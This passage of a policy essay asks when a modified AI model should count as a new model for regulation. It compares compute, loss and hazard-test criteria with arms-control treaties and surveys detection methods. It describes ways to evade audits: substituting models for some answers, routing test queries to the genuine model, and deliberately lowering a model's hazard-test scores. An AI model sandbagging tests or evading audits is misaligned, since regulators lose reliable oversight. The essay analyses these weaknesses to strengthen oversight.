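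Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took a similar view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published the same day. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article, he thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Much of the compute that improves a model may therefore go into finding the method, and would not appear in the total for the final run.

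Suppose a developer updates a model twice, each time with ten percent of the original training compute, and discovers a much better training method between the two updates. The second update could add far more capability than the first, but a rule that used compute to decide when a changed model counts as new would treat them alike.

### Loss on fixed text

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. At each point in the text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these values is the loss, also called log-perplexity. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50, 80 and 20 percent, its loss would be (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.61) ÷ 3 = 0.84.

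On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models on a private sample of its own computer code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, according to the German site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-4o scored about 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761. In more familiar terms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47. (These are geometric averages, e raised to minus the loss.)

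Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as larger training runs, but it is difficult to compare between developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 3,000-character text equally well, with a total loss of 600. If one divides it into 750 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.50. Measuring loss per character solves this problem, provided that both developers use the same text. In this example, it gives 0.20 for both models.

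A percentage threshold would be harder to justify for loss than for missile length, because nobody knows how low loss can go. It can't reach zero, since some text is unpredictable. Anthropic reported a loss of 0.250 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, measured on different text from OpenAI's. That is a fall of 5 percent, but if the lowest possible loss were 0.20, the part that a better model could remove would have fallen by 26 percent.

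The choice of text also affects the measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample was small. A developer could publish its sample so others could check the result, but then someone could train a model on it and get a misleadingly low loss.

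### The argument over perplexity

OpenAI published these figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He wanted "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. He expected further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, where a model would typically give the correct token a probability of about 50 percent.

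His case was that new abilities emerge mainly from progress in prediction, often before anyone has thought to test for them. A single number for general ability could therefore give warning when specific tests did not. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts, and it works the same way no matter how much of the research is done by AI.

Kaplan agreed that loss was an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit, including that it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reproduces the figures he used. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

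| OpenAI model | Loss of base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.2 percent and the capability score rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

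These examples are strong evidence against using loss alone, which Pachocki had not proposed. They are weaker evidence against using total training compute, because the table doesn't include the compute used for reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when their base models' loss stays the same. Ivanov fitted a line to 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict each model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). By this estimate, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov found nearly the same result whether loss was measured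 on code, web pages or other text, but was unsure whether it would hold for the leading companies' private models, particularly if a cap pushed them to put more effort into post-training.

Kaplan's next objection was that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse than it should. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also uses this example. Kaplan described subtler methods, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, or training partly toward a goal other than predicting the next token. Neither customers nor employees care directly about a base model's loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by making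 these changes.

Kaplan's remaining objection was that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, where a model can learn from a badly designed reward to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. He reported results for four Claude models post-trained at about the same time. On an automated audit in which lower scores mean less misaligned behavior, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. He called this preliminary, partly because the largest model also seemed the most aware that it was being tested. He accepted OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor, but he thought the monitoring models would improve too.

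The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself had listed four difficulties with using loss: comparing developers, connecting loss to practical tests, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing the lowest value loss can reach. Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning, alongside general capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. They disagree mainly about how much weight a binding limit should give to loss. Kaplan has the better argument on that question, but his evidence on alignment should be treated with some caution because Anthropic has an interest in avoiding a cap on pretraining.

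Loss has a more basic weakness as a test for a changed model. The base model's loss stays the same whatever the developer does afterward, so it could identify a stronger base model but not a heavily post-trained version of an old one. A developer could measure the finished version's loss instead, but training a model to solve problems can make it worse at predicting ordinary text, so its loss might rise as it becomes more capable.

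A given drop in loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that improvement in capability scores did not speed up nearly as much.

### Capability and hazard tests

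Test scores come closest to throw-weight because they measure what a system can do, but a single benchmark works only over a limited range. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93 is impossible without cheating. Under a rule that required a five-point improvement on MMLU, no model would now count as new.

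The Epoch index avoids this ceiling by combining tests of different difficulty. *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the research group that publishes it, explains that the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))),

where θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. Suppose a benchmark has d = 150 and a = 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50 percent, and one with 160 should score 73. But an increase from 180 to 190 only raises the score from 95 to 98 percent, so one needs a harder benchmark to tell those two models apart.

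The index distinguishes between generations of models better than between updates. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.1, with a range of 153.0 to 157.2, and GPT-5.3 Codex 156.2, with a range of 153.7 to 159.7. The ranges overlap so much that the order of the two models is uncertain. Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic's version, which relies mostly on private tests, gives o3 a score of 149, while Epoch's gives it 147, although the two scales are not directly comparable, according to the notes.

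Models with similar general scores can also differ in how dangerous they are. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 performed close to the larger Opus 4.8 but was much worse at cybersecurity tasks than the company's current Opus models. A regulator concerned about cyberattacks would need to test cybersecurity skill separately.

Hazard tests of this kind can be slow and imprecise. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices try to complete a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Suppose two versions of a model were compared by giving each to a different group of 20 novices, and six succeeded with the old version and ten with the new one. Even if the versions were equally helpful, chance would produce a gap of at least four about a quarter of the time. Open Philanthropy, a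 foundation that funds AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role that governance plans expect of them.

Developers can lower a model's test scores by giving it poor prompts or too little time, or by training it to do badly on certain questions. Kaplan thought this was harder than manipulating loss, because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie in a way that auditors could more easily detect. This argument is convincing for general abilities such as programming, which customers pay for, but less so for dangerous ones, since a model that answers test questions about pathogens poorly would lose few customers.

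### Same weights, different system

Users can change what a system does without changing the base model's weights, training compute or loss. They can write better prompts, connect the model to a browser or laboratory equipment, or run several copies as a team. They can also use more compute on each task. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in five percent of its attempts, and the user can check whether an attack works. If the attempts are independent, 50 of them have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

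Extra run-time compute doesn't always help this much. OpenAI's "Pro" versions spend more time on each answer to be right more often, as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* describes for GPT-5.5. On the Epoch index, o3-pro scored only 0.5 points above o3, and GPT-5 Pro only 0.3 points above GPT-5, well within the margin of error. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 was much larger, but o1 had also been trained to use a long chain of reasoning. More time seems to help most when a model has been trained to use it or when someone can check the answers.

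Safeguards can also change without any change to the model itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Mythos is for approved users in fields such as cybersecurity. Comparing their weights would show one model, but a hazard test might give quite different results for each.

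A missile is partly like an AI model in that its performance depends on how it is equipped and used. Its owner can give it better guidance or a different front section without changing the stages. The owner can also trade payload for range, so START set a standard distance for calculating throw-weight. A capability test could likewise specify the tools, prompts and compute that the model may use.

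But a missile's stages and propellant limit how much it can carry over that distance, and its owner has to build and usually flight-test any new hardware. A standard test doesn't limit what people can do with a model outside the test. Anyone with access to the model can try a new technique, perhaps one nobody had thought of when the developer tested it, and share it with other users within hours. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers would introduce protections before a model's measured abilities reached a dangerous level.

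## How could an outsider tell whether a model has been changed?

An outsider can often detect that a model has changed by sending it a few short queries. Finding out how much it has changed is far harder. The EU's rule depends on how much training compute went into a change, which no known test of a model's weights or answers shows. An inspector would need the developer's records or access to its data centers to find out.

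### With the weights

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and in practice any change to a file changes its hash. A developer can publish the hash of the model a regulator tested without revealing the weights. An inspector can later compute the hash of the model in use and check whether the two match. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes attaching signed claims about the training data, code and run times to the hash. The signature ties the claims to that exact file but doesn't prove they are true.

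A hash can't show how much a model has changed. Months of retraining give a model a new hash, but so does changing the last decimal place of one weight or saving the same weights in another file format. A rule that treated every new hash as a new model would be like a missile treaty that treated any difference in a missile's measurements, however small, as a new type.

An inspector who has both sets of weights can also compute the distance between them exactly, but the distance alone is a poor measure of how much training was done, because it depends heavily on the training method. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compared ordinary fine-tuning of a small model with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. One step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step, and LoRA needed 256 steps to cover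 the same distance.

### Testing for descent

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained from the same random starting weights. The test compares the order of the models' internal units. This order doesn't affect the answers, as the earlier example of two swapped units showed. It is set by chance in the starting weights, and later training normally doesn't change it. If one model descends from another, its 17th unit will usually match the other model's 17th unit best. In unrelated models, the best match could be in any position. Even with only ten units, unrelated models would match in perfect order about once in 3.6 million cases (10! = 3,628,800), and real layers have thousands of units.

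They tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2. The test gives an exact false-alarm rate, which holds however the other developer trained its model.

A developer can hide a real relationship between two models by shuffling the units after training. A more robust version of the test compares two sets of internal signals that an evader would have to shuffle in the same way. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, but its error rate is supported only by experiments, not by a proof.

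The test is good at detecting whether one model descends from another because it is unaffected by most of what training changes. One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of training since Llama 2, or 37.5 percent of the amount used to train Llama 2. That is slightly more than the EU's one-third threshold, yet the test still clearly identified Llemma as a relative of Llama 2. The test also treats a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher if the two models started from different random weights, so it would miss the kind of copying that New York's legislature wanted to cover.

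In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested, without access to the weights, whether one model was derived from another. They sent random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and unrelated "control" models, then counted how often the possible parent and each control gave the same first token as the suspect. If, for example, the suspect matches its possible parent on 45 percent of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 40 percent, the five-point gap is strong evidence of descent, because the typical error in that difference is about 1.3 percentage points.

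The researchers tested their method on more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80 to 90 percent of the real descendants, and 90 to 95 percent of its identifications were correct. Choosing the prompts well cut the number needed to about 500. But the models had at most four billion weights, and the researchers did not test the method against a developer who was trying to hide a model's origin. The method also depends on good controls. When the researchers used only four controls, chosen at random from the more varied of their two collections, fewer than one in ten identifications was correct.

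When Nikolić and colleagues raised the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 on that collection, the share of descendants they found rose from 56 percent to 77, but the share of accusations that were correct fell from 95 percent to 92. The extra prompts revealed weaker similarities, which unrelated models can also share. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports a worse result for another shortcut, which looked perfect during development but found only half of the related pairs among new cases.

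### Detecting a change through queries

An auditor who only wants to know whether a service still runs the same model can compare two samples of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced the standard version of this test in *Model Equality Testing*. They collected about 250 answers from the reference model and another 250 or so from the service, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts.

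Suppose an auditor compares answers to the same prompt token by token. On average, two answers from the reference model match at 12 of 50 positions, and so do two from the service, but an answer from the reference model matches one from the service at only nine. The gap suggests that the models differ, but it could be chance. To check, the auditor randomly shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and reports a change only if fewer than five percent of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large.

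This test typically caught a change 77 percent of the time when the model had been quantized, meaning its weights were stored with fewer digits, or made to put a hidden watermark in its text. It caught fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models failed the test, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

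Later methods are much cheaper. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and Chauvin and colleagues showed that tracking these probabilities after a one-letter prompt could reveal a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23 percent of the services they could reach through one large gateway reported these probabilities.

The same group's next method needs only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. For example, a model asked for its single most likely answer might waver between "red" and "blue". Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that the model always answers "blue". An unchanged model would give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, but would do so on all of five such prompts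 only about once in a thousand checks.

The researchers therefore sent each of five prompts three times, or 15 queries per check. Given one changed and one unchanged model, the method ranked the changed one as more different about 90 percent of the time, and 87 percent when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Before any checks, finding suitable prompts took up to about 1,500 queries on most services, and the researchers found none for about a fifth of the services.

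The auditor also has to record the baseline answers before the change. An auditor who starts only after suspecting a change has the same problem as the American analysts who needed data on the SS-13 after its flight tests were over.

### What defeats these tests

Output tests can detect changes unrelated to the weights. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded as many as 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and the company took weeks to notice. Over four months that year, Chauvin's group found 37 suspected changes on 189 services but couldn't distinguish new models from new software or hardware. When the group asked providers about the changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

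A provider can also deceive an auditor by substituting another model for only some of its answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the two-sample test did no better than chance when a provider used a quantized model for only 20 percent of its answers. A provider can also recognize likely test queries and send them to the genuine model, or stop reporting probabilities.

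Even honest providers add hidden instructions and use different randomness settings, and an auditor who allows for these differences may miss real substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that two earlier tests, adjusted in this way, never caught a provider that used another model for ten percent of 200 requests.

Its own method first corrects for settings that affect all the answers, then counts the answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. On each of 26 honest services, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9 percent of audits. In 13 of 16 trials of different substitutes and settings, it caught ten percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time. But it caught none when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. That is discouraging for a "new type" rule, which would have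 to distinguish successive versions from one developer. The auditor must also run the claimed model, so the method can't be used on a closed model without the developer's help.

Outright fraud may be fairly rare among ordinary providers. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified models from their one-word answers and found that 92 of 96 services matched the model they advertised. Only one of the other four was clearly serving a different model.

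### Inside the data center

Hardware can close some of these gaps. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer that even its operator can't read or alter. Before any data goes in, the hardware signs a statement of what software it has loaded, and outsiders can check that statement. This process, called attestation, could prove that a service is using weights with a particular hash. Cai and colleagues found that it reduced a busy server's output by less than three percent. A provider has to agree to use it, however.

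Attesting a whole training run is harder. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most widely available environments still cover only the main processor, which is often too slow for full-scale training. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), however, describes chips that extend the sealed area to the processors used for AI.

Alternatively, an inspector can check the developer's records by replaying a few short stretches of training, chosen at random. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest training runs from different random starts end with different weights, so the inspector can't simply repeat the whole run. But a short stretch is repeatable, apart from small rounding differences, if the developer has saved the weights at its start and the data that followed. If the developer has falsified five percent of the stretches, replaying 60 gives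 a 95 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

The inspector can also calculate the training compute from verified records. For 1,000 steps of four million tokens each on a model with 70 billion weights, the usual formula gives about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The inspector can then rule out unrecorded training after the run by checking that the last saved weights have the same hash as the model in use. The records would still omit any compute the developer used outside the run.

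These methods are immature. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combined occasional replays with quick checks of the model's behavior, but tested this only on models with 100 million to two billion weights. In principle, a developer could instead supply a mathematical proof of the training, which would keep its weights and data secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a system, which links the hash of the starting model to that of the final one. According to *OVIG* (2026), proof systems still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

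### Would a small fine-tuning run be visible?

Records cover only the training that a developer declares. To find a hidden run, an inspector would have to notice the computers running it, and a small run needs very few. The 70-billion-weight model from the EU example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and we can assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice.

| Added training | Compute | On one server with 8 chips | On 1,000 chips |
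|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of the original, as in the web-browser fine-tuning described earlier | 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.3 days | 26 minutes |
| Limit on post-training in a proposed treaty | 10²³ FLOP | 1 year | 2.9 days |
| One-third of the original, the EU's indicator | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 21 years | 61 days |

The treaty limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). An inspector might well notice a thousand chips training for two months but could easily miss a single server training for a weekend, even though such a run can improve a model considerably.

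Sensors on each chip might detect the training that changes a model. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power drawn by one chip and could distinguish training from ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. But suppose a site has 1,000 chips and only eight are training. If the sensors wrongly flagged three percent of the others, the inspector would have about 30 false alarms along with the eight real cases. Longer measurements would help if the errors were random.

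Measuring a whole building's power is cheaper but less sensitive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models fine-tuning as a regular pulse in power use, slower than the pulse from pretraining, against the irregular demand from users' queries. Fine-tuning on eight chips out of thousands would probably add too little power to be noticeable.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could also split the training among several sites or disguise it as ordinary use. Reinforcement learning already resembles ordinary use, since much of it consists of generating answers. Proposed security devices for AI chips could record the compute used and the amount of reinforcement learning, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), but they would not cover data centers that lack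 them.

### Which measurements have a known error?

A measurement can support a legal threshold only if both sides know how often it is wrong. The table separates the quantities that meet this condition from those that don't.

| Quantity | Access needed | Is the error known? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two models are identical | Both files, or their hashes | Yes, practically zero |
| Whether two models share an origin | Both sets of weights | Yes for false alarms, but evasion can hide a relationship |
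| Whether two models share an origin | Queries | Only from trials on small models without evasion |
| Whether a service's answers have changed | Queries and earlier answers | Yes for false alarms if the service's settings stay the same; no for missed changes |
| Compute in a declared training run | Records, saved weights and replays | In principle, but not yet shown for the largest models |
| Compute in undeclared runs | Every place where training could occur | No |
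| How much more capable the model has become | Enough access to test it thoroughly | No, because a test can miss abilities that better prompts or tools would reveal |

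## What would a "new type" rule for AI models look like?

The missile record suggests a rule that requires fresh safety tests for a new model instead of banning it. Regulators would compare each version with the last fully tested one. They would treat a version as new if the developer had added too much training compute since then or if its score on a hazard test had risen too much.

This design is an inference from the treaties, not an existing proposal. Two recent works apply arms control to AI, but neither builds on the treaties' definitions of a new missile. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites START and a nuclear test ban as precedents for numerical limits. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) uses the history of the test-ban talks to discuss how the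 United States and China could monitor large training runs.

### One model, three changes

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and evaluators run a full set of safety tests on it. The developer then makes two general updates and does a much smaller fine-tuning run that happens to make the model far better at hacking. The hazard scores below are hypothetical and show the share of hacking tasks that each version completes.

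| Version | Added compute | Compared with the previous version | All additions compared with the original | Hazard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | None | 20% |
| First update | 10²⁵ FLOP | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Second update | 10²⁵ FLOP | 17% | 40% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned version | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.3% | 40.4% | 41% |

A one-third rule that compares each version with its predecessor never triggers. If regulators instead add up the changes since the original, the model counts as new at the second update, when the total reaches 40 percent.

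After the fine-tuning run, the total is still above one third only because of the earlier updates. If evaluators fully test the second update and restart the count there, the fine-tuning adds 0.3 percent. Only a capability criterion would then classify the fine-tuned model as new. If the limit is five points above the last fully tested version, the 17-point jump makes the model new.

After the second update, the model scored only four points above the original, so the update would not have met the capability criterion. It might still have given the model dangerous abilities that the hacking test doesn't measure. A compute criterion is useful here because evaluators would know to test the model again without having to guess which ability had changed.

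### Where existing proposals would draw the line

MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. The post-training limit is lower because developers have already published the weights of many powerful models. Governments can't stop people from using those copies, but they may be able to stop large modifications. If the model in the example predates the agreement, the draft would prohibit all three changes, because each update uses 100 times the post-training limit and the fine-tuning run uses twice the limit.

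MIRI would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but it chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. That is a strong reason for a treaty that must stop a training run in advance, but a weaker one for a rule that only requires tests, because the developer can train the model and then test it before putting it to use.

The draft's articles on training set a limit for each run but include no rule for adding runs together. A developer could split the fine-tuning into three runs of about 7 × 10²² FLOP, each below the limit. Each would still need advance approval, which the draft requires for any run above 10²² FLOP. Avoiding approval too would take more than 20 runs. The draft defines a training run broadly, so inspectors could argue that the pieces were one run, but a rule for adding them up would avoid that dispute.

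*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) combines several criteria for when a company that modifies someone else's model would have regulatory duties. The original model would already have to be subject to regulation, and the company would need either to have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or to have another reason to think the risk had become unacceptable. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks relevant to high-risk fields, or a large amount of added compute. The company would then register with the authorities and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken measures to reduce it.

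Williams and colleagues suggest that "large" could initially mean 10 percent of the compute threshold that makes an original model subject to regulation. If that threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, a large change would be one that used 10²⁴ FLOP. Each update in the example would exceed that amount. The fine-tuning run would not, but its hazard score would give the company another reason to suspect unacceptable risk. They also mention a simpler option, in which the original developer blocks or more closely checks fine-tuning that uses more than 10 percent of the original model's training compute. In the example, that limit would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than the fine-tuning run used.

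| Rule | Each update of 10²⁵ FLOP | Fine-tuning with 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the previous version's compute | Not new | Not new |
| One third of the original compute, added up until the next full test | Second update is new | Not new |
| MIRI's draft, for a model that predates it | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Williams and colleagues, 10% of a 10²⁵ threshold | Above the line | Below the line, but the hazard score may count |
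| Williams and colleagues, 10% of original compute | Above the line | Below the line |
| Five-point rise in hazard score since the last full test | Not new | New |

Other proposals classify changes by technique or by effect. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a scheme by Hacker and Holweg in which system prompts and minor fine-tuning are insubstantial changes, while heavier fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback are substantial. Classifying by technique resembles the treaties' rule that any change of propellant made a missile new. This approach works less well for AI because a short reinforcement learning run may change a model very little, and the scheme still needs a way to distinguish minor fine-tuning from heavier fine-tuning.

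*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a test for changes to AI systems that government agencies use to make decisions. A change would presumptively need a fuller review if it moved the system's results by more than a preset threshold. It might also need one if it altered the system's reasoning, even if the overall approval rate stayed the same. For example, the system might start relying on medical evidence instead of work history.

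### What should follow from the label?

Both sides promised in Article I of SALT II "to exercise restraint in the development of new types of strategic offensive arms", according to the text reproduced in the National Academies' *SALT II Treaty*. The treaty allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, so governments had a reason to avoid having a missile classed as new. START gave a new type its own warhead count, which was a reason to seek that classification.

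A fresh test seems the best default for a changed AI model. If regulators wrongly call a model new, the developer loses some time and money, and the tests may still reveal something useful, so regulators can act on weaker evidence than the United States needed to call the SS-25 a new type. START's separate count only partly applies to AI. One test result can cover every identical copy of a model, but AI rules have no overall limit like START's 6,000 warheads.

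A ban makes more sense when the aim is to stop progress. For example, under Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how long both countries would gain from such a pause. Available compute keeps growing while the frontier stays fixed, so a country that secretly resumed development could catch up faster as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. The other country then has less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring. Both countries gain from the pause for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

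These figures rest on assumed payoffs and are not forecasts. But if the mechanism is right, a treaty that bans new models especially needs a definition that inspectors can check easily. Gan does not model the choice of definition, so this conclusion is an inference.

A delay is a milder consequence. The waiting period Amodei proposed for capabilities research would cover only models "with significantly greater capabilities". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. If developers could decide that most improvements were not significant, the delay would presumably be shorter.

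The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests using a date instead. Companies could do AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This avoids having to define "significantly greater", but someone must still decide whether an update restarts the waiting period. If updates don't, a developer can keep improving an "old" model. If every update does, a developer that fixes a security flaw must wait nine months before using the repaired version for research.

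### Which version should be the baseline?

SALT II's fixed baseline prevented a country from making a large change through many small ones, and that lesson applies to AI. But a baseline that never moves would work badly. In the example, every version after the second update would be at least 40 percent above the original, so even a trivial correction would make the model count as new again. START avoided this problem by adding each newly declared type to its list of baselines.

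For AI, the baseline could move forward each time a version goes through the full tests, and only then. Anthropic's 2024 policy worked roughly this way. If a version that had passed only a quick check could become the baseline, small changes could accumulate without a full test.

The rule should also specify which tested model a changed model is compared with. The Soviet Union could defend the SS-25 as a modified SS-13 because SALT II let the owner choose any of its older missiles for the comparison. An AI developer with several tested models should have to use the one the changed model started from. Regulators can check this if they have the weights, since tests of whether one model descends from another work well unless the developer tries to hide the relationship. A smaller model distilled from a larger one has no such starting model, so the simplest solution is to treat any model with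 its own pretraining run as new.

An old AI model is much easier to retest than an old missile. American analysts could not go back and collect better data on the SS-13, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model and run it again years later. If evaluators invent a better hacking test in 2028, they can give it to both the 2026 baseline and the new version. The rule should therefore require developers to keep the baseline's weights, along with any tools and instructions used in its tests.

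### One criterion or several, and in which direction?

Under both treaties, crossing a single threshold could make a missile new. But START counted throw-weight only if the first stage had also changed, which kept it hard for a missile to qualify as new.

AI developers usually want to avoid the "new" label, so a rule should apply it to any model that meets at least one criterion. Williams and colleagues say that a good criterion would be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad. Compute is easier to measure than a dangerous ability, but a hazard test is a better proxy for risk. If a rule required a model to meet both criteria, a model that either one missed would avoid the label, as would the fine-tuned model in the example.

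A developer might occasionally want its model to count as new, however. Suppose a regulator restricts a model after an accident. The developer could retrain it slightly, call it new and argue that the restriction no longer applies. START's approach fits this case better. The restriction should continue to apply to every model descended from the original until tests show that the developer has fixed the problem.

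A decrease in throw-weight could make a missile a new type under SALT II but not under START. An AI rule needs to specify which direction of change counts for each measurement. On a hacking test, only a higher score should count, while for safeguards the dangerous change is a decline.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes such a decline in a model that recommended urgent medical care in 29.0 percent of cases before a fine-tuning run and 10.8 percent after. A rule triggered only by gains in ability would miss this change. The EU's rules on high-risk systems could cover it, but they set no numerical threshold, so deciding whether the change requires a new assessment takes legal judgment.

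The size of a model should not count in either direction, because small models often match older and larger ones.

### When should a developing model's values be frozen?

SALT II let a new missile's design change during flight testing before freezing its dimensions. AI developers also need freedom to experiment, and a model may change every day during training, so testing each day's version as a separate model would make little sense.

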